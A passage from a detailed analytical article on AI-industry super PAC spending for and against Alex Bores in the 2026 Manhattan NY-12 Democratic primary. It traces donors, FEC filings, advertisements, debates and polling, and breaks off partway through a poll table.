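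The timing was bad for Bores because federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis that month, and most of the candidates in the district, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE. Vlasto said openly that the group had changed the subject because ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary, and that it would run whatever campaign worked best.

That weekend Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations carrying the advertisement. The campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" and complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the advertisement before Monday. Think Big kept running it. Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that he publish a full account of his products, clients and pay at Palantir.

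City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reported that Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014, when it already worked for ICE. By the time he left in March 2019, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He said he had worked on contracts with agencies such as the Justice Department and Veterans Affairs, but never on its contract with ICE. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he also refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. His campaign said that software he had helped patent in 2018 was used to read banks' loan records for the Justice Department, and that ICE had not used it.

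So his time at Palantir overlapped with its ICE contract, but that does not show that he worked on the contract or that ICE used anything he built. In the advertisement, Think Big treated the overlap as proof of both. He could well have earned hundreds of thousands of dollars in nearly five years at Palantir, but Think Big did not back up its claim that he earned it by building and selling technology for ICE.

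Bores's own account has weaknesses too. In 2022 he said he had quit when Palantir decided to renew the contract without safeguards he had recommended. ICE did not renew it until August 2019, five months after he left. Cass said he had expected the renewal and made plans to leave once it became clear that Palantir would let ICE's deportation division use its software. But The Intercept had reported in 2017 that the division already had access, and people inside and outside the company had called on it to drop the contract long before Bores left. He had lined up a job at another software company before leaving, though Cass said he gave up an offer of stock options. Bores did not describe any internal objection beyond conversations with colleagues.

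None of this shows that his objection was insincere, since people often take a while to leave a job they have doubts about. But voters had to take his word, and his campaign's, for much of the story. Five current and former employees interviewed for Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* considered the attacks opportunistic, and some thought the advertisements misrepresented his record.

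Bores returned the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was supporting a network that condemned Bores for having worked there. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. The filings support this, showing that a Lonsdale company gave American Mission $250,000. Lonsdale did not pay for the Palantir advertisement, though he was a declared backer of the network that ran it.

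At the start of February, Leading the Future put out another ad about Palantir on social media, this one about donations to Bores from the company's employees. Bores had disclosed some of these in October, when he said Palantir employees had given $15,200 on his first day of fundraising, a little over 1% of the $1.2 million he raised.

### From $1.3 million to $8.2 million

The spending grew slowly at first. On 14 February, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed a total of $1.22 million spent against Bores since the start of the year, including about $125,000 in new digital advertising. The December spot brings the total to about $1.3 million. Smaller purchases followed in March, the largest about $257,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Think Big's spending slowed at the end of April and picked up again in May.

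Most of the increase in spending came in June. Transformer had counted $4.17 million early in the month. Think Big reported $6.47 million for 2026 alone in its 10 June notice, and Newsday reported $7.6 million shortly before the primary.

| Date | Think Big's total against Bores | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $0.12 million | First advertisement |
| Late January 2026 | $0.45 million | First two advertisements |
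| Mid-February | $1.3 million | FEC notice, plus December |
| May | $2.4 million | Reports then available |
| Early June | $4.2 million | Transformer's count |
| 10 June | $6.6 million | FEC notice, plus December |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million | Newsday |
| Final | $8.2 million | Transformer's count |

Nearly half the money was therefore spent in roughly the last three weeks, when early voting was about to start or under way. The final total was below the $10 million that Bores said the group had threatened to spend. He used the $10 million figure in his fundraising and in his essay for The Nation a week before the vote.

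Citation Needed, which tracks the network across 50 races, found that it spent $8.2 million against candidates. To the nearest $100,000, all of that money was spent against Bores. In the other races, the network paid for advertisements supporting candidates.

### "Bought and sold"

By June, Leading the Future had a third line of attack. On the night of a debate early that month, Think Big ran an advertisement calling Bores "bought and sold" (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). By then, super PACs with money from Anthropic and one of its investors were spending millions to elect him. Vlasto said his group had predicted from the start that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" would do this.

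Vlasto was right that Anthropic's money had helped Bores, but this does not show that Bores had written the RAISE Act for Anthropic or owed the company his candidacy. Bores introduced the bill in March 2025 and entered the race that October. Anthropic did not announce its gift to Public First's nonprofit until February 2026, after Think Big had run two advertisements against him. Public First was also set up explicitly to counter Leading the Future, so the attacks had to some extent brought about the support that Vlasto was complaining about.

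The original complaint about the RAISE Act had meanwhile become much weaker. Leading the Future accepted the amended law and had endorsed it by June, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. It都 kept spending against Bores, the law's sponsor. One reason may be that he wanted Congress to pass a stricter law than the version Hochul signed. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and the group did not spend against him. The choice of target is easier to understand if the group mainly wanted to show other politicians what happened to the legislator who led the effort to pass the bill.

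### OpenAI and its president

Opponents of Leading the Future often described it as OpenAI's super PAC. Chris Larsen, the Anthropic investor who paid for one of the groups supporting Bores, said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats." Leading the Future's FEC filings show donations from OpenAI's president and his wife, but none from the company.

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had not donated to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it added. The statement followed a tense meeting in May at which employees had pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group. Jason Wolfe,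 an OpenAI alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

The company did not mention Lehane's role. Lehane had told WIRED that he helped set up Leading the Future and had generally consulted with Brockman on political giving, but was not involved in running the group. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, which is suggestive but far from confirmation.

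Nathan Leamer, who ran Build American AI, told Transformer in text messages in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. The nonprofit does not publish its donors, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI was one of them.

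In the same statement OpenAI criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Days later Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor it used was behind several anonymous accounts on X. The watchdog group the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts. Lorenz had earlier found a campaign linked to Leading the Future that paid influencers to spread messages about China. Transformer did not connect either episode to the race in Manhattan, where Think Big spent under its own name.

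Not all of OpenAI's staff took their president's side. By early June, Transformer had counted 21 contributions from OpenAI employees to Bores's own campaign, totaling $57,500.

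## February to June 2026: the groups that spent for Bores

Super PACs supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Think Big spent against him, most of it in June. Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC accounted for nearly all of the spending for him. News coverage often treated these three groups as Anthropic's. Fortune's headline for *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, an Associated Press story by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), credited Anthropic with spending $10 million to rescue Bores. Anthropic does not appear among the buyers of advertisements in the race. However, its chief executive, some of its employees and one of its investors gave money to super PACs on Bores's side, and the company gave $20 million to a nonprofit connected to one of those super PACs.

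### Public First and Jobs and Democracy PAC

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network in the months after Leading the Future's launch. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth cited an earlier conclusion that the AI industry was on course for the kind of political dominance crypto had achieved, "unless something changes". Danieleth considered Public First's plan to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections such a change.

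Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit, heads the network and has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races, Defending Our Values for Republican ones, and a bipartisan committee called Public First. The bipartisan committee has bought no advertisements itself and mainly passes money to the others. According to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026), the nonprofit wants safety standards and transparency rules for AI, and wants states to keep the power to set their own.

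Think Big attacked Bores two months before Jobs and Democracy PAC spent anything on him. The dates therefore don't support Leading the Future's claim, reported in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress made a better argument in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). He said that Leading the Future's founders were responding to Anthropic's growing involvement in state AI bills, and that without it "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He could be right about the lobbying even though Leading the Future was first to spend on elections.

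Jobs and Democracy PAC began with a $450,000 purchase for Bores in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). It spent little more on him until late spring, and Axios reported that its total was still only about $470,000 at the end of March. By early June Transformer had counted $3.0 million, less than Think Big's $4.2 million at the time. The committee reported a total of $3.9 million in a notice to the FEC covering purchases up to 9 June.

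The committee's usual published total is $13.1 million. By that figure, about $9.2 million, or 70%, came in the last two weeks, when many people were already voting. In the final full week, the committee bought television time, digital advertisements, newspaper pages, digital billboards and a $3,330 truck billboard, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*.

The committee presented Bores as someone the industry was punishing for the RAISE Act. Its spokesperson told The New Republic that "candidates who champion AI guardrails shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech." Carson wanted Bores to win, but he told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." If so, the group was spending $13 million to influence a choice between two candidates it found acceptable. The spending makes more sense as a way to assure other politicians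 that Public First would defend them if Leading the Future attacked.

### Anthropic's $20 million

Anthropic (2026) announced its gift to Public First Action on 12 February, a week before news broke of Jobs and Democracy PAC's first purchase for Bores. The company complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards. It said the nonprofit would support public education about AI and work with politicians of any party who shared certain priorities, including openness about frontier models, limits on AI chip exports, and opposition to federal preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards than the states had.

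Journalists described the gift as campaign money. Reuters, citing the company's statement, reported in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates". Bloomberg Government described it the same way in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The New Republic later wrote that Anthropic had given the $20 million to a PAC.

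In October, however, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an article for The Intercept, that Anthropic had stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. The information comes from a statement Anthropic (2026) published on 21 July, when it gave the nonprofit more money. The company wrote that both donations were "exclusively" for public education and policy work, and that the nonprofit could not use either to affect a candidate's election at any level of government.

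Anthropic's statements therefore support The Intercept's account, and the restriction covers the February gift as well as the July one. The reports that the money was for candidates went further than the February announcement, which did not promise to support any candidate's election but did not mention a restriction either. Anthropic stated the restriction in July, four weeks after Bores lost. The July statement implies that it had applied from the start, but the company has not published the gift agreement, so outsiders cannot verify this.

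A gift restricted to other purposes can still help a group spend on elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it another $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can pay for its education work with the company's money and move some of the $20 million it had planned to spend on that work into elections, without breaking the restriction.

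Tax law limits this, because electoral work cannot be the nonprofit's primary activity. If that means electoral work must be less than half of its spending, the company's restricted gift in the example would raise the nonprofit's legal limit on election spending from just under $15 million to just under $25 million.

Nobody outside Public First Action can tell whether it used Anthropic's gift in this way. But Anthropic knew the group had affiliated super PACs when it gave the money.

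Anthropic also had a business interest in the laws that the network was defending. Critics cited in Citation Needed's *Public First* suggest that the company is promoting rules that would benefit it. Anthropic had addressed this kind of criticism in its February announcement, writing that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. The RAISE Act's main duties apply only to those developers. But Anthropic has opposed some rules that would apply to it. In 2024, Sludge noted, it objected to parts of an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred.

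### Who paid for Jobs and Democracy PAC's advertisements

Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, according to Transformer. Public First Action gave $15.4 million of this and the Public First super PAC gave $4.05 million. Transformer's list of top donors accounts for only about $250,000 of the remaining $1.3 million. Nearly all of that $250,000 came from individuals, including $100,000 from Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, and $50,000 from Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

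About three-quarters of the money came from a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Carson told the Associated Press that Public First had raised $30 million from "nongovernmental organizations" before Anthropic gave anything. He did not want the network seen as a tool of the company, and described the fight as one between "two philosophical movements" rather than "two billionaires."

Public First Action's fundraising totals are consistent with his account. The group had raised at least $50 million by April, according to Sludge. A week after the primary, it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February. The company's share therefore fell from about two-fifths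 in April to a quarter at the end of June. Anthropic is better described as the network's largest publicly named donor than as its chief funder, as Citation Needed calls it.

Public First Action's other donors had given more than the $15.4 million that went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so the group could easily have kept to Anthropic's condition. The identities of those donors remain mostly unknown.

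The smaller stream of money, through the Public First super PAC, leads back to Anthropic much more clearly. The committee's FEC report for April to June lists these contributions up to 12 June:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million on 4 May.
- Four Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in June: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000).
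- Kate Woolverton, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000 in June.

Over the same period the committee gave Jobs and Democracy PAC $3.3 million in four payments, including a final $2 million on 12 June. The committee had about $446,000 at the start of April. Even if all of that and all of Woolverton's gift went into the payments, at least $2.6 million must have come from Amodei and the four employees. Jobs and Democracy PAC pooled this money with its other income, so nobody can match a donor to a particular advertisement. But the PAC spent about $10 million on Bores after the start of June, and Amodei's personal money very probably helped pay for it. Anthropic's condition did not apply to gifts from its staff.

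Voters could not have learned this from the FEC's records before the primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC had to report the transfers it received, but they came from the Public First super PAC, which did not report Amodei's gift until 15 July, 22 days after the vote.

### You Can Push Back

The money behind Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, was much easier to trace. Its FEC report for May listed $3.516 million in contributions since the start of the year, all but $1,500 of it from Larsen. The committee gave his occupation as chief executive of Ripple, a cryptocurrency company.

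Larsen invested in Anthropic and would benefit financially if it did well, but that alone does not show why he gave. A federal safety law of the kind Bores wanted would have put duties on Anthropic too. Larsen told the Associated Press that he was responding to threats, which he attributed to OpenAI, "to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation." The committee's reports up to the end of May show no money from Anthropic or its employees.

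The group paid $1.9 million on 23 April for advertisements that began running in early May. Nearly 90% of the money went on television and the rest on digital advertising. It was then spending more to support Bores than Jobs and Democracy PAC was. It bought more advertisements in June. Its share of the commonly cited $19.26 million total for pro-Bores groups works out at about $4.3 million.

That final sum is more than Larsen had given by the end of May, when the group had only $580,000 left. In a notice filed on 9 June, the group also reported spending $949,259 in support of Manny Rutinel, a candidate in Colorado's 8th district. It must have received much more money in June, most likely from Larsen again, but the report for May does not cover June contributions.

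You Can Push Back had also spent more than $1 million on operating costs by the end of May. These included $350,000 for consulting on a "field program", which usually means canvassing and other direct contact with voters. The committee did not report these costs as independent expenditures, so they are not in the published totals, even if some of the work was for Bores.

Politico found new social media accounts posting pro-Bores content during the campaign. You Can Push Back's report for May describes its payments to consultants only in broad terms, such as "digital campaign management", so it doesn't show whether the group was connected to accounts like these.

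### Dream NYC

Dream NYC was the smallest of the three and the first to raise money. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave it $50,000 on 15 December 2025. This was four weeks after Leading the Future named Bores as its target and two months before Anthropic announced its gift. Transformer reported that by the end of March Ziegler had given $290,000 and Dylan Mavrides, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, had given $100,000.

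Ziegler gave Dream NYC another $500,000 on 5 May, according to the group's pre-primary report to the FEC. That brought his total to $790,000, about two-thirds of the $1.2 million the group had raised by 3 June. The next largest donor was Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an OpenAI employee, who gave $200,000 in April. A second Jane Street trader, Zane Grube, gave $50,000.

The group spent about $1.84 million on Bores. It bought a little television time in February and, starting in mid-April, spent $729,000 on thirteen mailings. Most of the rest went on television and digital advertising from the end of May. On 3 June it had only about $104,000 in the bank, but half its spending came after that date. Unless it left bills unpaid, it must have received at least $800,000 more in the last three weeks of the campaign. Its pre-primary donor list ended too early to show the source of that money.

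Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC had the same treasurer, Jorge Badillo, and the same mailing address in Washington. These links would have made it easy for the groups to divide the work, with one sending mail while the other bought airtime. They do not prove that the groups did so, because professional treasurers often keep the books of several committees. Dividing the work would have been legal, since the ban on coordination stops a super PAC from planning with a candidate but not with another super PAC.

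### Gifts from AI employees to Bores's campaign

AI workers also gave directly to Bores, within the legal limits on donations to candidates. Transformer had counted these contributions by 4 June:

| Employer | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

The five totals add up to about $357,000, slightly less than the $364,000 Bores reportedly raised from employees of major AI labs in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The two counts must use different definitions of an AI lab or different ways of identifying its employees. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer's software groups donors by the employer they name on the form, so it would miss anyone who left that line blank or gave an employer it did not recognise.

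Anthropic's employees gave about half of the $357,000, although Google, Microsoft and Meta are far larger companies. OpenAI's employees gave less to the campaign, but they gave at least $262,500 in total to Bores and groups supporting him, including Ceron Uribe's gift to Dream NYC and $5,000 from Dillon Bowen to the Public First super PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave far more, $25 million, to Leading the Future, which worked to defeat Bores.

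### Adding up the $27 million

Several different totals for the race appeared in the press. Most of the differences come from which groups each author counted.

| Group | Spent on Bores | In Sledge's $21.3 million | In Rogelberg's $27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (for) | $13.1 million | Yes | Yes |
| You Can Push Back (for) | about $4.3 million | No | Yes |
| Dream NYC (for) | $1.84 million | No | Yes |
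| Guardrails Alliance (for) | $0.29 million | No | No |
| Think Big (against) | $8.15 million | Yes | Yes |

Sledge counted only the two big networks, Public First and Leading the Future. Adding You Can Push Back and Dream NYC brings the total to $19.26 million for Bores and $27.41 million in all, which Rogelberg rounded to $19 million and $27 million. Both totals can be reached without counting Guardrails Alliance, a group that, according to Citation Needed, bought $285,000 of advertising for Bores on 18 June.

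AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, published a figure of $26.3 million for advertising by everyone in the race. That includes people with no connection to AI, so the figure is not a slightly lower count of the same money.

Shortly before the vote, Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million on Bores through five "dark-money super PACs", which it did not name. The phrase is misleading because super PACs have to disclose their donors, though it partly fits Jobs and Democracy PAC, which got most of its money from a nonprofit that doesn't have to.

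The $21 million figure may still be close to the truth, because sources disagree about how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent. Citation Needed puts it at $13.2 million. Transformer, whose tracker uses the same FEC filings, put it at $15.03 million on 1 December. With Transformer's figure, the three main groups would have spent about $21.2 million for Bores, and both sides together about $29.3 million.

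Some of the gap may come from the way the committee reported its purchases. Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer told the FEC in the committee's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) that a vendor had fully refunded one digital advertising purchase, but that the filing software still listed the original amount as an independent expenditure. He did not say in the letter which candidate the purchase was for. He also said the committee had tightened its procedures after the FEC questioned whether it had filed some spending notices on time.

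Citation Needed's list has other possible duplicates in mid-June: six digital purchases of exactly $294,142 between 15 and 17 June, and five of exactly $114,285 on 16 June. These could be separate bookings at a fixed price, or the committee could have reported the same booking more than once. If five of the six larger entries were repeats, the true total would be almost $1.5 million lower. $27 million is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by a couple of million dollars in either direction.

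### How much of it was Anthropic's

Rogelberg wrote that two AI companies "had just spent $27 million" on the seat. No filing or company statement shows that either company did. OpenAI says it gave nothing to any super PAC, and Anthropic says it barred the nonprofit it gave to from spending the money on elections.

Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave roughly $3.5 million of the $19.26 million, if Jobs and Democracy PAC used their gifts for Bores. That includes at least $2.6 million through the Public First super PAC, Leike's $100,000 and Ziegler's $790,000. "Anthropic-linked" fairly describes Dream NYC, which got most of its known money from one Anthropic employee, in the same sense that Leading the Future is linked to OpenAI through Brockman. The term is less accurate for You Can Push Back, whose $4.3 million is linked to Anthropic only through Larsen's investment.

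That leaves about $11 million, more than half the spending for Bores. Most of it came from Public First Action, a nonprofit whose main donors, apart from Anthropic, are still unknown.

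## February to June 2026: the candidates, the debates and the polls

While AI donors concentrated on Bores, three of the best-known politicians in the district backed Micah Lasher. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him on 9 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia. Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed him.

### Lasher and his former bosses

Lasher, 44, had worked for all three, as an aide to Nadler from 2007 to 2009, Bloomberg's chief lobbyist in Albany from 2010 to 2012, and Hochul's policy director from late 2021 to early 2024. In between, he was chief of staff to the state's attorney general, lost a State Senate primary by 294 votes, and spent about three years at Sidewalk Labs, an urban-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Hochul chose him over Bores, who had co-hosted a fundraiser for her the year before.

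He had sat in the Assembly only since January 2025, so he ran on his work for other politicians as well as his own votes. He told voters he had helped pass state laws on gun control, abortion access and the minimum wage. At the first televised debate he presented himself as someone "who's done the work, and who knows how to fight back". In his victory speech he said he wanted to rebuild the Democratic Party in Washington as a real opposition to Trump (City & State, *Micah takes Manhattan*, 2026).

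His platform was well to the left of Bloomberg's politics. It included Medicare for All, the abolition of ICE, a national right to abortion and higher taxes on billionaires. He also opposed the war in Iran.

Micah Lasher's campaign had a web page for super PACs, *Media*, which opened by saying that Lasher had written a bill to stop super PAC spending "because he believes pages like this shouldn’t exist". The campaign then set out which voters should get which message. It said all likely voters "should see", especially during the news, that Lasher had gone to Minnesota to stand up to ICE. Women should read about his work on abortion, and younger voters should learn about billionaires' taxes and the Iran war "while on the go and in their mailboxes".

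Political consultants call this a "redbox". Campaigns may not ask super PACs for advertisements, so they describe what voters should see and let the groups infer the rest. "See" presumably meant television and "on the go" meant phones. The campaign did not list AI among its messages.

### Bloomberg's $10 million

Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, according to Gothamist. That was more than Think Big spent against Bores. Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher* lists only one super PAC backing Lasher, Stand for New York PAC, which had spent $8.66 million by mid-June, mostly on television and other media.

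Lasher, a longtime critic of big money in politics, defended the gift by arguing that Bloomberg was popular in the district and was countering Silicon Valley's influence, while Schlossberg accused Bloomberg of trying to "buy" the seat (Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race*). Lasher's defence was weak at first, because the AI groups had spent more on opposing Bores, his main rival, than on supporting Bores. It became stronger in June, when the groups supporting Bores spent most of their money.

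By the first debate on 4 June, outside groups had spent over $7.5 million supporting Lasher and $6.3 million supporting Bores, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). They had spent $4.1 million against Bores and only $129,000 against Lasher. Nuestro PAC then raised the total against Lasher to $2.0 million by mid-June. Gothamist put all outside spending in the race at more than $39 million. AI-funded groups spent $27 million of that, and Bloomberg's gift and Nuestro PAC can account for nearly all of the remaining $12 million or so.

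### Bores and the other candidates

Bores also ran on his record as a legislator. At a forum on 15 April he said he had passed 30 bills in the Assembly, about as many as Congress had passed in 2023. "When you deliver real results, you make real enemies," he added, referring to the attack advertisements (West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Take on Key Issues, Trump in Panel at 92NY* (2026)). He described himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win any office in New York State.

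He also had support from established Democrats. Carolyn Maloney, who represented the Upper East Side in Congress for three decades, endorsed him, and so did Representative Pat Ryan. Several large unions endorsed him as well, including the city's teachers' union. He couldn't name a policy disagreement with Lasher when an interviewer asked him for one.

Jack Schlossberg, whom former House speaker Nancy Pelosi endorsed, argued that the party needed a new generation of leaders who could reach people through social media. He promised more public housing and an end to the federal limit on state and local tax deductions. Ending the limit would mostly benefit people with high incomes.

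George Conway had been a Republican for most of his career and joined the Democratic Party only in 2025. He promised to serve one term and devote it to removing Trump from office. By 3 June he had raised $6.6 million, the most of any candidate. Schlossberg had raised $3.9 million, Bores $3.7 million and Lasher $2.6 million.

Nina Schwalbe, the public-health specialist, ran as a progressive and did not appear in most of the debates. At the one major televised debate that included her, she greeted her opponents as "the boys" and said, "I guess somebody decided there should be a mom in the room" (New York Daily News, 2026).

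Mayor Zohran Mamdani lived and voted in the district but endorsed nobody, although he took sides in the city's three other competitive congressional primaries. His endorsement might have helped a candidate, since Emerson College Polling found in May that 66% of the district's Democratic primary voters approved of his work as mayor. But neither of the two leading candidates was an obvious choice for him. In late February, Bores had 19% among Mamdani's voters and 22% among those of his mayoral opponent, Andrew Cuomo. Lasher had 22% among Mamdani's voters and 16% among Cuomo's.

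### The AI money in the debates

The forum on 15 April was mostly friendly. By the first televised debate, which the local station PIX11 held on 4 June, Lasher and Schlossberg were both attacking Bores over his donors.

The first question was about protecting jobs from AI. Lasher answered that he, not Bores, had been "standing up to Big Tech for more than a decade". He had worked at Sidewalk Labs for part of that time. Lasher also said Bores told voters only "half the story" about AI money, because he left out Anthropic, which was spending a million dollars to elect him, and a crypto billionaire who was spending $3.5 million (Izaguirre). The $3.5 million matched what Chris Larsen had given You Can Push Back by the end of May. The million-dollar figure did not match the spending of either Anthropic, which had bought no advertising in the race, or Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had spent about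 $3 million.

Lasher also brought up Bores's "A" rating from a group that promotes crypto. Schlossberg said the main question was whether regulators were "in the pocket of the AI industry". He called Bores's proposed rules "a dream come true" for technology companies, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the millions that AI investors and executives had put into defeating Bores.

"With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" Bores replied. He called the attacks "Trump disinformation", a reference to Trump donors among the funders of Leading the Future. That didn't answer the charge, since Larsen and Public First were paying for advertisements that supported him. His claim that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won was a better argument, although the known donors behind the attacks included OpenAI's president but not the company itself.

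Viewers heard the same argument in the commercial break, when three of the five ads were about Bores. The first was Think Big's "bought and sold" spot. In the second, a robotic voice said it was an AI super PAC designed to destroy him. The third presented him as a champion of working people.

City & State's reporter thought the attacks might make Bores look like the candidate the others feared most, but that they also undermined his main claim, that he would stand up to Big Tech. Conway called the exchange a "triangular firing squad". Afterwards Lasher told reporters that Bores was "perpetrating a fraud on the voters". Lasher kept up this theme on election night, when he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children.

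Bores again faced the most sustained attacks at a 9 June debate held by the television channel NY1 and the radio station WNYC, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026).

### What else they argued about

The candidates were fairly close on AI policy. Bores proposed a tax on AI use, charged by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes), and public ownership stakes in AI companies. Schlossberg wanted to give ownership to workers who help train the models that replace them, and Conway wanted to tax companies that replace workers with AI. All four had recently used AI, according to Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026).

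They differed more on Israel, in a district with the country's largest Jewish population. Schlossberg supported a ban on sending Israel offensive weapons. Conway opposed banning either offensive or defensive weapons. Lasher and Bores talked mainly about diplomacy at the PIX11 debate, but both generally favoured continuing military support, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). None of the four would call Israel's conduct in Gaza a genocide. Bores disowned an endorsement from the left-wing group Our Revolution because of the group's position on Israel. The subject also came up at forums for Jewish voters. At one, held at Temple Emanu-El, the candidates discussed aid to Israel and the Iran war, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish concerns at the forefront of closely contested race to succeed Nadler* (2026).

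The candidates clashed less over the cost of living. Bores and Lasher both blamed high rents on a shortage of housing, and Lasher wanted the federal government to push states and cities to build more. Utility bills were also a concern because Con Edison, the main supplier, had won approval to raise electricity rates by 10% and gas rates by 15% over three years. Schlossberg wanted AI data centres to supply their own renewable power, while the other three called for a return to green energy.

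On most subjects, Conway said that nothing would improve while Trump was president. Lasher said in April that he wanted Trump impeached but thought it impossible, and Schlossberg replied that Democrats "should do hard things". By June all four candidates supported efforts to impeach Trump. They also agreed on taxing people who earned over $1 million a year, banning members of Congress from trading stocks, and taking former mayor Ed Koch's name off the Queensboro Bridge.

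The candidates differed little on policy, so voters were choosing largely on experience, personality and trust. The source of Bores's support therefore mattered more than it might have in a race with a clear ideological divide.

### The polls

At least eleven public polls covered the primary between February and June. City & State's *Poll* (2026) reported that Conway's campaign paid for the first survey by the polling firm GQR, which announced the result in *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). The Grand Penn Community Alliance paid for a poll that was mainly about rebuilding Penn Station (Honan, *Polling Results*, 2026). PIX11 sponsored Emerson's poll, and AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, commissioned its own (AARP, 2026). Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) and Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) list no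 sponsor. Schoen Cooperman Research and Tavern Research also polled the race.

All but AARP surveyed likely Democratic primary voters of any age. The results are percentages.

| Dates | Pollster (sponsor, if known) | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 Feb | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| 22–25 Feb | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
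| 25 Feb–2 Mar | GQR (Conway campaign) | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| 26–27 Feb | Public Policy Polling | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 9–13 Mar | Hart Research Associates | 404 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
| 16–22 Apr | Honan (Grand Penn Community Alliance) | 300 | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 6–9 May | Hart, second poll | 400 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| 11–15 May | Tavern | 910 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
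| 12–14 May | GQR, second poll | 500 | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | 20, including other candidates |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling (PIX11) | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
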